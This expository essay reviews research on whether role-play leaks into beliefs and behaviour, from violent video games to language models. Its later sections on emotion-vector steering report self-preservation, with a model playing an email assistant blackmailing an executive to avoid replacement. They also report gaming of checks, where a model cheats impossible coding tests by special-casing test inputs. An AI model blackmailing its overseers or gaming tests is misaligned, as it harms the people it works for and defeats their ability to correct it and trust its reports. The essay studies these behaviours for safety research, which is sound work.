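For stories, Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives on beliefs, attitudes, intentions*, found a correlation of 0.17 between exposure to a story and beliefs that fit it, in studies with 7,376 people in total. Squaring this gives about 2.9 percent of the variation in beliefs, roughly eight times the share for games. The correlation itself is only about three times as large, so quoting the squared figure alone can exaggerate how much two effects differ. The two results are also hard to compare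 because researchers often ask about a story's subject soon after people have finished it, whereas the studies of games measured changes in everyday conduct months or years later.

### Selection, contagion and export

Aggressive teenagers may simply prefer violent games. In a study of German schoolchildren, Maria von Salisch and colleagues found that more aggressive children came to prefer violent games, but did not find that the games made children more aggressive. Boys also play violent games more than girls do and get into more fights, which would produce a link between gaming and aggression even if the games had no effect.

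Adjusting for earlier aggression removes some of this problem. But suppose a 13-year-old has new friends who fight and play shooting games. His first questionnaire may show nothing unusual. A year later he plays the games and gets into fights. The games seem to have made him aggressive, when his friends were responsible for both. Questionnaires also measure aggression imperfectly, so adjusting for their results leaves some of the original difference in place.

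Experiments can avoid this by assigning games at random. But laboratory experiments are usually short. In a common test of aggression, players choose how loud a blast of noise to send an opponent, and someone who has just played a competitive game may treat the test as another round.

In a much longer 2019 experiment by Simone Kühn and colleagues, adults played the violent game *Grand Theft Auto V* daily for two months, played the peaceful game *The Sims 3* daily, or played no game. The researchers found no significant differences in aggression between the groups at the end or two months later. This is good evidence against a large effect in adults, but the study was too small to detect an effect as small as 0.059, and teenagers might respond differently.

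If violent games do make some players more aggressive, this could be export rather than contagion. A teenager might notice that threats work in the game, conclude that they would work at school and try them there. This would be export, even though the idea is a bad one. It would be contagion if he became quicker to shove people without coming to think that shoving was useful or justified. A questionnaire that only counts shoves can't distinguish these cases, but a researcher could also ask players what they think violence achieves and see whether their opinions change along with their behavior.

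Some aggression after a game has nothing to do with what the player imagined. In experiments published in 2014, Przybylski and colleagues found that games with frustrating controls left players feeling more aggressive, whether or not the games were violent. Someone who throws his controller because the buttons don't work is angry about something real, so his anger isn't leakage from the fiction.

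### Whether an effect this small matters

Prescott and her colleagues acknowledged that the effect they found was small, but considered it reliable. Many psychologists also argue that small effects can add up. In 2019, David Funder and Daniel Ozer suggested that an effect with a correlation of 0.05 explains very little about any single event but could matter fairly soon if it accumulates. The effect of violent games could accumulate because millions of teenagers may play them for years.

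Suppose that 10 percent of teenagers get into a serious fight each year, that aggression follows a bell curve, and that violent games cause aggression with a coefficient of 0.08. If every teenager's violent play rose by one standard deviation, about 11.5 percent would fight, or 15,000 more in every million. With the coefficient of 0.012 from the better-designed studies, there would be only about 2,000 more. Either increase would matter if the games really caused it.

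Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson doubt that the effects of violent games on aggression are large enough to matter. They treat correlations below 0.10 as too small to matter in practice, partly because flaws in a study can easily produce correlations of that size. They also argue that if the effects of violent play built up over the years, studies that followed young people for longer should have found larger effects, but those studies found smaller ones.

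Their cutoff of 0.10 is somewhat arbitrary, and a smaller effect on something as serious as violence could still be important. The result for longer studies also doesn't rule out effects that accumulate, because the games a child reports playing at 12 may be a poor guide to what he plays at 16. But their point about flaws is harder to answer. Adding participants reduces errors due to chance, but it doesn't help if boys who exaggerate their fights also exaggerate how much they play. So a correlation of 0.059 across 21,000 people is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could still come entirely from bias.

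The American Psychological Association took a position between the two sides in 2020. It said there was a small, reliable link between violent games and aggressive outcomes such as yelling and pushing, but not enough evidence to link the games to violent behavior.

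## Tests of leakage in language models that play roles and voice emotions

Researchers have begun to look for similar effects in language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A user can tell a model to be Charles Darwin in 1882, and it will discuss barnacles and deny knowing about DNA. It can also write as a grieving widow or a ruthless trader. The character a model presents in its output is its persona. This can be an assigned role, like Darwin, or the default helpful assistant.

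A model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. To choose each token, it turns the conversation so far into long lists of numbers, called activations, and uses them to calculate what should come next. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that control this calculation, and they normally stay fixed during a conversation. The same model with the same weights therefore writes both Darwin's lines and the assistant's.

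An actor who plays Darwin had her own beliefs before she took the part, so we can ask whether the part changed them. A model's ordinary answers can serve as a similar baseline. Asked how light travels, the default assistant won't appeal to the luminiferous ether, a substance that physicists of Darwin's day thought carried light. If a model playing Darwin answers that light travels through the ether, that isn't leakage, because the role calls for it.

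Leakage would be an effect that the role doesn't call for. While the model is playing Darwin, its activations might start to represent the ether as real. After the user ends the game, the model might still bring up the ether when someone asks about light. The role might also affect the model's actions, since many models now run programs, send emails and manage files. For example, a model that has been playing a reckless trader might take more risks with the user's actual money.

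Whether a role can persist after the game ends depends on how the model acquired it. A user's instructions don't change the model's weights, so a role that comes only from those instructions can carry over only through text. Within the same conversation, the lines the model wrote as Darwin remain in its context, and it can draw on them for every new token. In a new conversation, the model computes its answers as if the game had never happened, unless the system has saved notes from it. Without such notes, the role can't return as the student actor's walk did days later on campus. Training a model to be Darwin changes its weights, so it may affect every later conversation.

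### Whether there is a player behind the part

A pretender knows that she is pretending, but it isn't obvious that a language model contains anyone who could know this.

In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds proposed treating a chatbot's behavior as role-play, which lets us describe it in ordinary psychological words without attributing to the chatbot human characteristics it lacks. If a chatbot pleads not to be switched off, we can say that it is playing a character who fears being switched off. On this view, the default assistant is also a role, so a model that stops playing Darwin has only moved from one role to another.

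*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, develops the idea. A model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. One might be a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story well, the model has to keep track of what each character wants and knows, as an author would. The model learns to simulate many such characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Marks and colleagues think it is sensible to attribute beliefs and goals to the assistant, as we do to David, even if we should be warier of attributing them to the network that simulates them both.

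They are unsure how much of a model's behavior this explains, and they describe two extreme possibilities. At one extreme, the network is like an alien creature wearing a mask, which acts out the assistant for reasons of its own. Playing a part might then change the creature as well. At the other, the network is like an operating system that runs the assistant as a simulation and has no aims beyond doing so accurately. A role like Darwin could still leak into the assistant, but there would be no one behind the assistant for it to affect.

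It is also unclear whether the assistant plays Darwin or Darwin replaces the assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3.3 70B often takes on a human persona as soon as a user assigns one, but still seems aware that it is playing a role when asked directly. In one reply, it said it was a large language model but also an engineer. The researchers then pushed its activations away from those typical of the assistant. In one example, where they had told the model to be a researcher, it now denied being a language model.

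We would expect this if the assistant normally stays in the background while the model plays an engineer, and if the researchers had removed it. But the only evidence is what the model wrote. Preschoolers can say a monster is pretend and still avoid its box. A model may likewise have learned to give the right answer to a common question without that answer affecting anything else.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers describes the entity we talk to as a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. These terms let us discuss what guides a model's behavior without first settling whether it has a mind. Chalmers argues that the quasi-agent is a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than the model in the abstract or the computer it runs on. If so, a new conversation is a poor test for the after-effects of a role, because a different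 quasi-agent would be answering. A fairer test would be to end the role and continue the same conversation.

### Measuring what a model treats as true

Testing whether a role leaks into a model's beliefs, or quasi-beliefs, requires evidence besides its answers, because the role dictates those. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) uses truth probes, which are simple formulas that use a model's activations as it processes a statement to score how true the statement seems.

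The researchers built their probes from 800 true statements and 800 false ones. They recorded the model's activations at the end of each statement and found the weighted sum of those numbers that best separated the true statements from the false ones. They could then use the same weights to score a new statement, such as one about the ether. For some comparisons, they rescaled the scores so that the average false statement gets 0 and the average true statement gets 1.

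They assigned 15 personas from the past to Llama 3.3 70B and a smaller model, Qwen 3 8B. Ten were historical figures, including Darwin, Marie Curie, Machiavelli and Richard Nixon. The other five were generic types, such as a Victorian spiritualist, included because a famous person's biography might affect the results in ways unrelated to the period.

For each persona, the researchers compared two sets of 120 false statements. One set contained errors the person would probably have believed, such as Darwin's belief in the ether, and the other contained claims on similar topics that the person would have recognized as false. The second set serves as a control, because a role might simply disturb the model and make all falsehoods look truer. If playing Darwin changes what the model treats as true, the model should favor Darwin's own errors over claims he would have rejected.

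Sturgeon and colleagues induced the personas in several ways. In the simplest, they told the model in a prompt who it was, how to talk and what it couldn't know. In another, they put up to 32 questions and answers about the person's life into the conversation without naming the person. In a third, they trained the model on 300 answers that another model had written in character. The most thorough method, character training, began with a short document describing the character's voice and outlook. The researchers trained the model to prefer answers that fitted this document over its usual ones, then trained it on descriptions of itself written as the character.

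The models did take on the roles. With the prompt, Llama answered as the persona every time the researchers asked about things like its name, birthplace and occupation. After training on the 300 answers, it did so 98 percent of the time. With the biographical facts, it did so only about half the time, even when it had all 32.

### What playing Darwin changes

Training on in-character answers barely changed the truth scores, which run from 0 to 1. Scores for errors that a persona would have believed rose by an average of 0.05 in Llama and 0.04 in Qwen. In Llama they reached 0.43, compared with 0.86 for statements that were accepted in the persona's time and still are. A score of 0.43 is high for a falsehood, but most of it was presumably there before training. The probe may be responding to plausibility, since the ether is a more plausible idea than most false statements.

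The roles did have a more selective effect. All the methods made the errors that a persona would have believed look truer relative to the falsehoods it would have rejected, and the prompt and the in-character training did so for all 15 personas. Sturgeon and colleagues say that the role "protects" these errors. The word can mislead, because in their breakdown of Llama's scores, the Darwin-style prompts lowered the scores of every kind of statement, including plain truths, and Darwin's errors only fell less than the rest.

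Part of this effect may not depend on the role. When the researchers gave Llama biographical facts about the other personas, the gap between the two kinds of falsehood was 0.67, compared with 0.88 for facts about the right person. These are raw probe scores, not values on the 0-to-1 scale. Even neutral, encyclopedia-style facts produced a gap of 0.33. Reading about assorted people from the past may therefore be enough to make old errors score somewhat higher. In Qwen, only facts about the right person had a positive effect.

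The researchers also tested whether the models would stand by their claims when challenged. They inserted one of the persona's errors into the conversation as if the model had just asserted it, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." After in-character training, Llama defended the error only 14 percent of the time. It often took the claim back while staying in character.

A model playing Darwin well might also back down when told that many experts disagree, since the prompt described him as modest and willing to admit uncertainty. But when a statement was true and Darwin would have accepted it, the same models defended it 65 percent of the time. If modesty were the whole explanation, they should have given up these statements about as readily as the false ones. The models still treated Darwin's errors differently from his correct beliefs, although Darwin couldn't have told them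 apart.

In another test, the researchers asked a question whose answer depended on the error. With the ether, for example, they might ask how light crosses empty space. The model reasoned from the error 35 percent of the time, like an actor who says her lines well but hasn't thought through what would follow if they were true. This falls a little short of the inferences toddlers make at a pretend tea party.

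In this experiment, ordinary role-play leaked only slightly into what the model treated as true. A model's own habits can also influence how it plays a character, as when an actor brings her own life into a part. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that where a character's persona and the model's own habits differed, the model was more cautious than the character.

### When training changes more than the performance

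Character training had a larger effect. Llama now defended its persona's errors 62 percent of the time and reasoned from them 70 percent of the time. When given falsehoods that the persona would have rejected, it defended them only 13.5 percent of the time, so the training hadn't just made it defend falsehoods in general. It also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did.

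The truth scores rose too, though Sturgeon and colleagues aren't entirely clear about how much. For Llama, they give 0.124 as the rise in the score of the persona's errors, but elsewhere as the gap in score between those errors and the falsehoods the persona would have rejected. The effect on Qwen was smaller. Character training therefore seems to have changed the models' representation of truth somewhat, but their behavior far more.

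For comparison, the researchers tested emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in general. They trained models to give bad medical advice, without assigning any historical role. The models then treated unrelated falsehoods as truer, especially denials of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible. In Llama, such statements rose by 0.28 on the measure of truth. The model defended false statements 56 percent of the time and reasoned from them 82 percent of the time.

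These numbers are hard to compare directly with Darwin's. The 0.28 comes from the topics that moved most, while neutral statements stayed near zero. Holocaust denial and belief in the ether also differ in many ways besides how the models came to express them. Sturgeon and colleagues did rule out one explanation, that the misaligned models had received more training. When they gave a character the same amount of training by the same method, its effects were still smaller.

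Emergent misalignment also isn't leakage from pretense, since nothing in the training marked the advice as pretend. Marking the behavior in this way can change the result. Marks and colleagues describe experiments in which models trained to write insecure code did not become broadly misaligned if the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. They compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches him to act, whereas praising him for actual bullying teaches him to bully. A label during training can therefore keep a learned behavior from spreading. The label "fiction" seems to do less for readers, who can still pick up false facts from stories.

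### What the probes can and cannot show

A truth probe finds a pattern that separates true statements from false ones, but Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern might track how coherent or likely a statement is. True statements tend to be more likely than false ones, so a probe for likelihood could do well on the original 1,600 statements. A sentence about the ether becomes more likely in a conversation with Darwin, and its score could rise for that reason alone, even if the model represents the ether as no more real than before.

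The researchers tried to check this by building a second probe to separate errors the persona would believe from falsehoods it would reject. The probe was right 95 percent of the time, but the pattern it used had almost nothing in common with the truth probe's. The model therefore seems to represent whether Darwin would say something separately from whatever the truth probe measures. This reduces the worry about likelihood but doesn't remove it, since a sentence can be likely for reasons other than Darwin's opinions.

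The researchers also found a weak but clear relationship between the scores and the model's behavior. The model would defend about 27 percent of personas' errors with unusually high scores, compared with 7 percent of those with unusually low scores. This suggests that the probe picks up something that affects what the model later says.

A model processes text in a series of layers, and a probe reads the activations at one of them. The researchers built their probes on plain text but used them on text in chat format. When they checked whether this mattered in Llama, the probe worked well at a late layer but did no better than chance at an earlier one, so they relied on the late layer for their main comparison. The breakdown by type of statement and the tests with other people's biographies deserve less confidence because they come from the earlier layer.

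The experiment's most important limit as a test of leakage is that the models were still in role during the main measurements. Prompted models still had their prompt, and models given in-character or character training also got a prompt telling them who they were. This is like asking an actor playing Darwin about the ether while she is still on stage. The experiment can show what happens to a model's representations during a role, but not what remains after the role ends.

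In a side check of whether the probe was stable, the researchers left out the persona prompt and scored the models that had been trained in character. They averaged the scores over all kinds of statements, and the average fell a little. We can't tell from this whether Darwin's errors in particular persisted. Repeating the main comparison without the prompt would be an easy way to find out.

### One set of emotion vectors for every character

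People's feelings leak out of pretense more readily than their beliefs do, so we might look for the same pattern in models. Models often write as if they had emotions, even when they aren't playing a character. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied what happens inside Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 when emotions are involved. They stress that their results don't show that the model feels anything.

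The researchers began with 171 words for emotions, such as "calm" and "desperate". For each one, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that way, without using the word. They averaged the activations over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average for all the emotions. This gave them an emotion vector, a pattern of activations typical of that emotion. They could then measure how strongly the pattern appeared in any other text.

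The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user wrote that he had taken Tylenol, that his pain was gone and that he felt great. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, a dangerous amount, the "terrified" vector became more active, although the user still sounded cheerful.

Sofroniew and colleagues derived the emotion vectors from stories about invented people, but the same vectors were also active when the assistant responded to a user. In dialogues, the model used one set of patterns for the emotions of whoever was speaking and a different set for those of the other party, whether the speaker was the user or the assistant. The patterns were much the same when the researchers relabeled the user and the assistant "Person 1" and "Person 2". The researchers found no emotion patterns that belonged only to the assistant, though they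 can't rule them out.

If a language model uses the same pattern for a desperate thief in a story and for a desperate assistant, writing the thief might affect the assistant. Shared machinery also makes leakage possible in people, whose pupils narrow when they imagine the sun. But it doesn't guarantee leakage. An author uses the same vocabulary for every character without confusing them, and the model may keep track of whose desperation it is by other means.

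### Whether an emotion persists

A character's emotion can leak into later text only if something in the model preserves it. A person who gets terrible news is still sad when she reads a cheerful sentence a minute later. But Sofroniew and colleagues found that the model's emotion vectors mostly follow the emotion that matters for the next few words, so they can change quickly as the text moves from one subject or speaker to another.

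The researchers also looked for a pattern that stays active for as long as a character has an emotion, even when she is talking about something else. They trained a new probe on dialogues in which a character expressed an emotion, hid it or discussed unrelated matters. When the conversation was about a neutral topic, the probe picked the right emotion out of 15 in 39 percent of cases, compared with about 7 percent for guessing. But in ordinary documents, the passages it responded to most had little to do with emotion, so the researchers concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the dialogues.

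Some emotional context does carry over. In one example, a user says that his marriage has been really hard lately in one version and really good in the other, then describes an anniversary party in the same words. The "happy" vector was slightly more active in the good version throughout the description of the party. The difference grew much larger just before the assistant began its reply.

This isn't leakage, because the state of the marriage is relevant to what the assistant should say about the party. But it does show how an emotion could carry over without staying active, since the model can recover it from earlier text when needed. Similarly, when a text mentioned a person again, the vector for that person's emotion became active again.

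Suppose a user has the model play a desperate thief, then ends the game and asks for help with a spreadsheet. Sofroniew and colleagues' results suggest that the "desperate" vector would probably become less active when the subject changed. If the user later mentioned the thief, it might well become more active again. That would be appropriate for a question about the thief, but it would be leakage if it also affected the spreadsheet.

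### What steering does to behavior

Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether the vectors affect what the model does. They used steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations, or subtracting it from them, as the model runs. Adding the "desperate" vector makes the model process the text as if it contained more of whatever that vector represents.

In one test, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant at an invented company. It learned from the emails that another system would soon replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed the executive 22 percent of the time. Steering it slightly toward desperation raised the rate to 72 percent, and steering it toward calm by the same amount reduced the rate to zero. The researchers used the early version because the final one was too good at recognizing such scenarios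 as tests to attempt blackmail.

Another test gave the model programming tasks that it couldn't complete honestly. In one, it had to add up a list of numbers faster than was possible. It could admit this or cheat, for instance by writing code that worked only for the lists in the test. Strong steering away from desperation brought the rate of cheating down to about 5 percent, and equally strong steering toward it raised the rate to about 70 percent. The model could cheat without writing anything that sounded desperate, so a reader wouldn't have noticed a difference in its text.

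This is strong evidence that the vectors influence action, because the researchers changed nothing else. It doesn't show that a model that voices desperation will then behave desperately. Steering holds the vector at an artificial level for as long as the researchers choose, and in the blackmail test they kept it up throughout, so the test doesn't show whether the vector would stay raised once steering stopped.

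For a voiced emotion to leak into later action, writing the emotion has to activate its vector, the vector has to be active again during the later task, and it has to change what the model does in that task. There is good evidence for the first step. In tasks from the model's training, the vectors were often most active where the model was playing a character with the matching emotion. Steering experiments support the third step. Evidence for the second step is missing, and the finding that vectors follow the immediate context gives some reason to doubt it.

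Any desperation that carried over from the thief to the spreadsheet might also be much weaker than what the researchers added by steering. They could check by measuring the strength of the desperation vector after the thief's last line, then steering by that amount in a new conversation. If behavior didn't change, the remaining desperation would be too weak to matter, at least for that task.

### Anxiety scores after traumatic stories

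Ziv Ben-Zion and colleagues took a simpler approach in *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (2025). They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a standard psychological questionnaire that measures how anxious a person feels at the moment, with scores from 20 to 80. GPT-4 averaged about 31 when given only the questionnaire, which would count as low anxiety in a person. After it had processed accounts of traumatic events, such as an accident or combat, it averaged about 68, which would count as high.

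The researchers then added relaxation exercises like those therapists use with patients. The average fell to about 44, still well above where it started. This looks like fear that continues after its cause is gone and that reassurance only partly relieves.

But the traumatic account was still in the conversation when GPT-4 answered the questions, so the model was processing it as it answered. After a soldier's account of an ambush, the model may also continue in the soldier's voice, or predict how someone who had just heard the story would answer. Either would produce a high score without any lasting change in the model. The relaxation exercises may have worked simply by adding calmer text.

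The researchers also measured only the questionnaire responses, so we don't know whether GPT-4 would have done anything else differently. A high score would be better evidence of leakage if the model also became, say, more reluctant to recommend a safe investment. Another useful test would be to tell the model that the story was over and ask it to answer as the ordinary assistant. If the score dropped back to 31, the first result would mostly reflect uncertainty about whose feelings the questions were about.

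GPT-4's score is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. But the study comes closer than steering experiments do to testing how a voiced or described emotion affects a model afterward, because any effect came from the text alone, without changes to the model's activations.

### After the role ends

The most informative experiments would end a role and then measure what the model does next. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) comes close to this. It describes an AI agent that had been chatting with a user on Discord, a messaging service, under the persona of "Paul". The agent lost its instructions to be Paul, but Paul's earlier messages were still in the conversation. When the user sent an ordinary greeting, the agent referred to Paul as someone else and denied that it could talk to the user on Discord.

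Here the role leaked less than one might expect. The conversation was full of Paul's messages, and the agent could still describe him, but it no longer spoke as him. Apparently, a persona's words in the conversation are not always enough to keep a model in the role. When the user objected that he was reading the agent's messages on Discord, though, it went back to speaking as Paul, apparently as normal.

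It is hard to tell whether the agent's return to being Paul was leakage. The user had given it good evidence that it was supposed to be Paul, so resuming the role may have been a sensible correction. It would look more like leakage if the agent had resumed the role after being told to stop. The case also began as an accident, and it concerns which identity the agent adopted, not whether Paul's opinions or moods affected its other work.

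*LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) studies how much of an unwanted persona remains over the course of a conversation, and its design could help with the more general question. Each test consists of five questions about the same situation, none of which asks the model to play the persona. The researchers also write a version of the fifth question that makes sense by itself and ask it in a new conversation. If the persona shows up more in the longer conversation, the earlier exchanges must have contributed.

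A researcher could test whether a role still affects a model's behavior after the role has ended. In one group of conversations, the model would play a desperate thief for 20 exchanges, then the user would say the game was over and ask for help with an unrelated task. In a second group, the model would summarize the same story without playing anyone, then get the same task. A third group would start with the task. If the model handled the task differently in the first two groups, that would suggest that playing the thief matters. A difference between the second and third would suggest that having the story in the conversation matters even without role-play.

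The task should also give the model something to lose by acting like the thief. Woolley and Phelps learned more about children's imagined socks once an adult actually needed a sock, and a programming task that allows cheating could serve the same purpose. During the task, the researcher could record the "desperate" vector without steering it, to see whether any change in behavior came with a change in the activations.

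A model that has learned a role through training keeps it after the conversation is deleted, because the role is in the weights. If the role is Darwin, telling the model that it is the ordinary assistant again might hide his opinions without removing them. A researcher would have to check whether they return when a user mentions barnacles or asks how light gets here from the sun.
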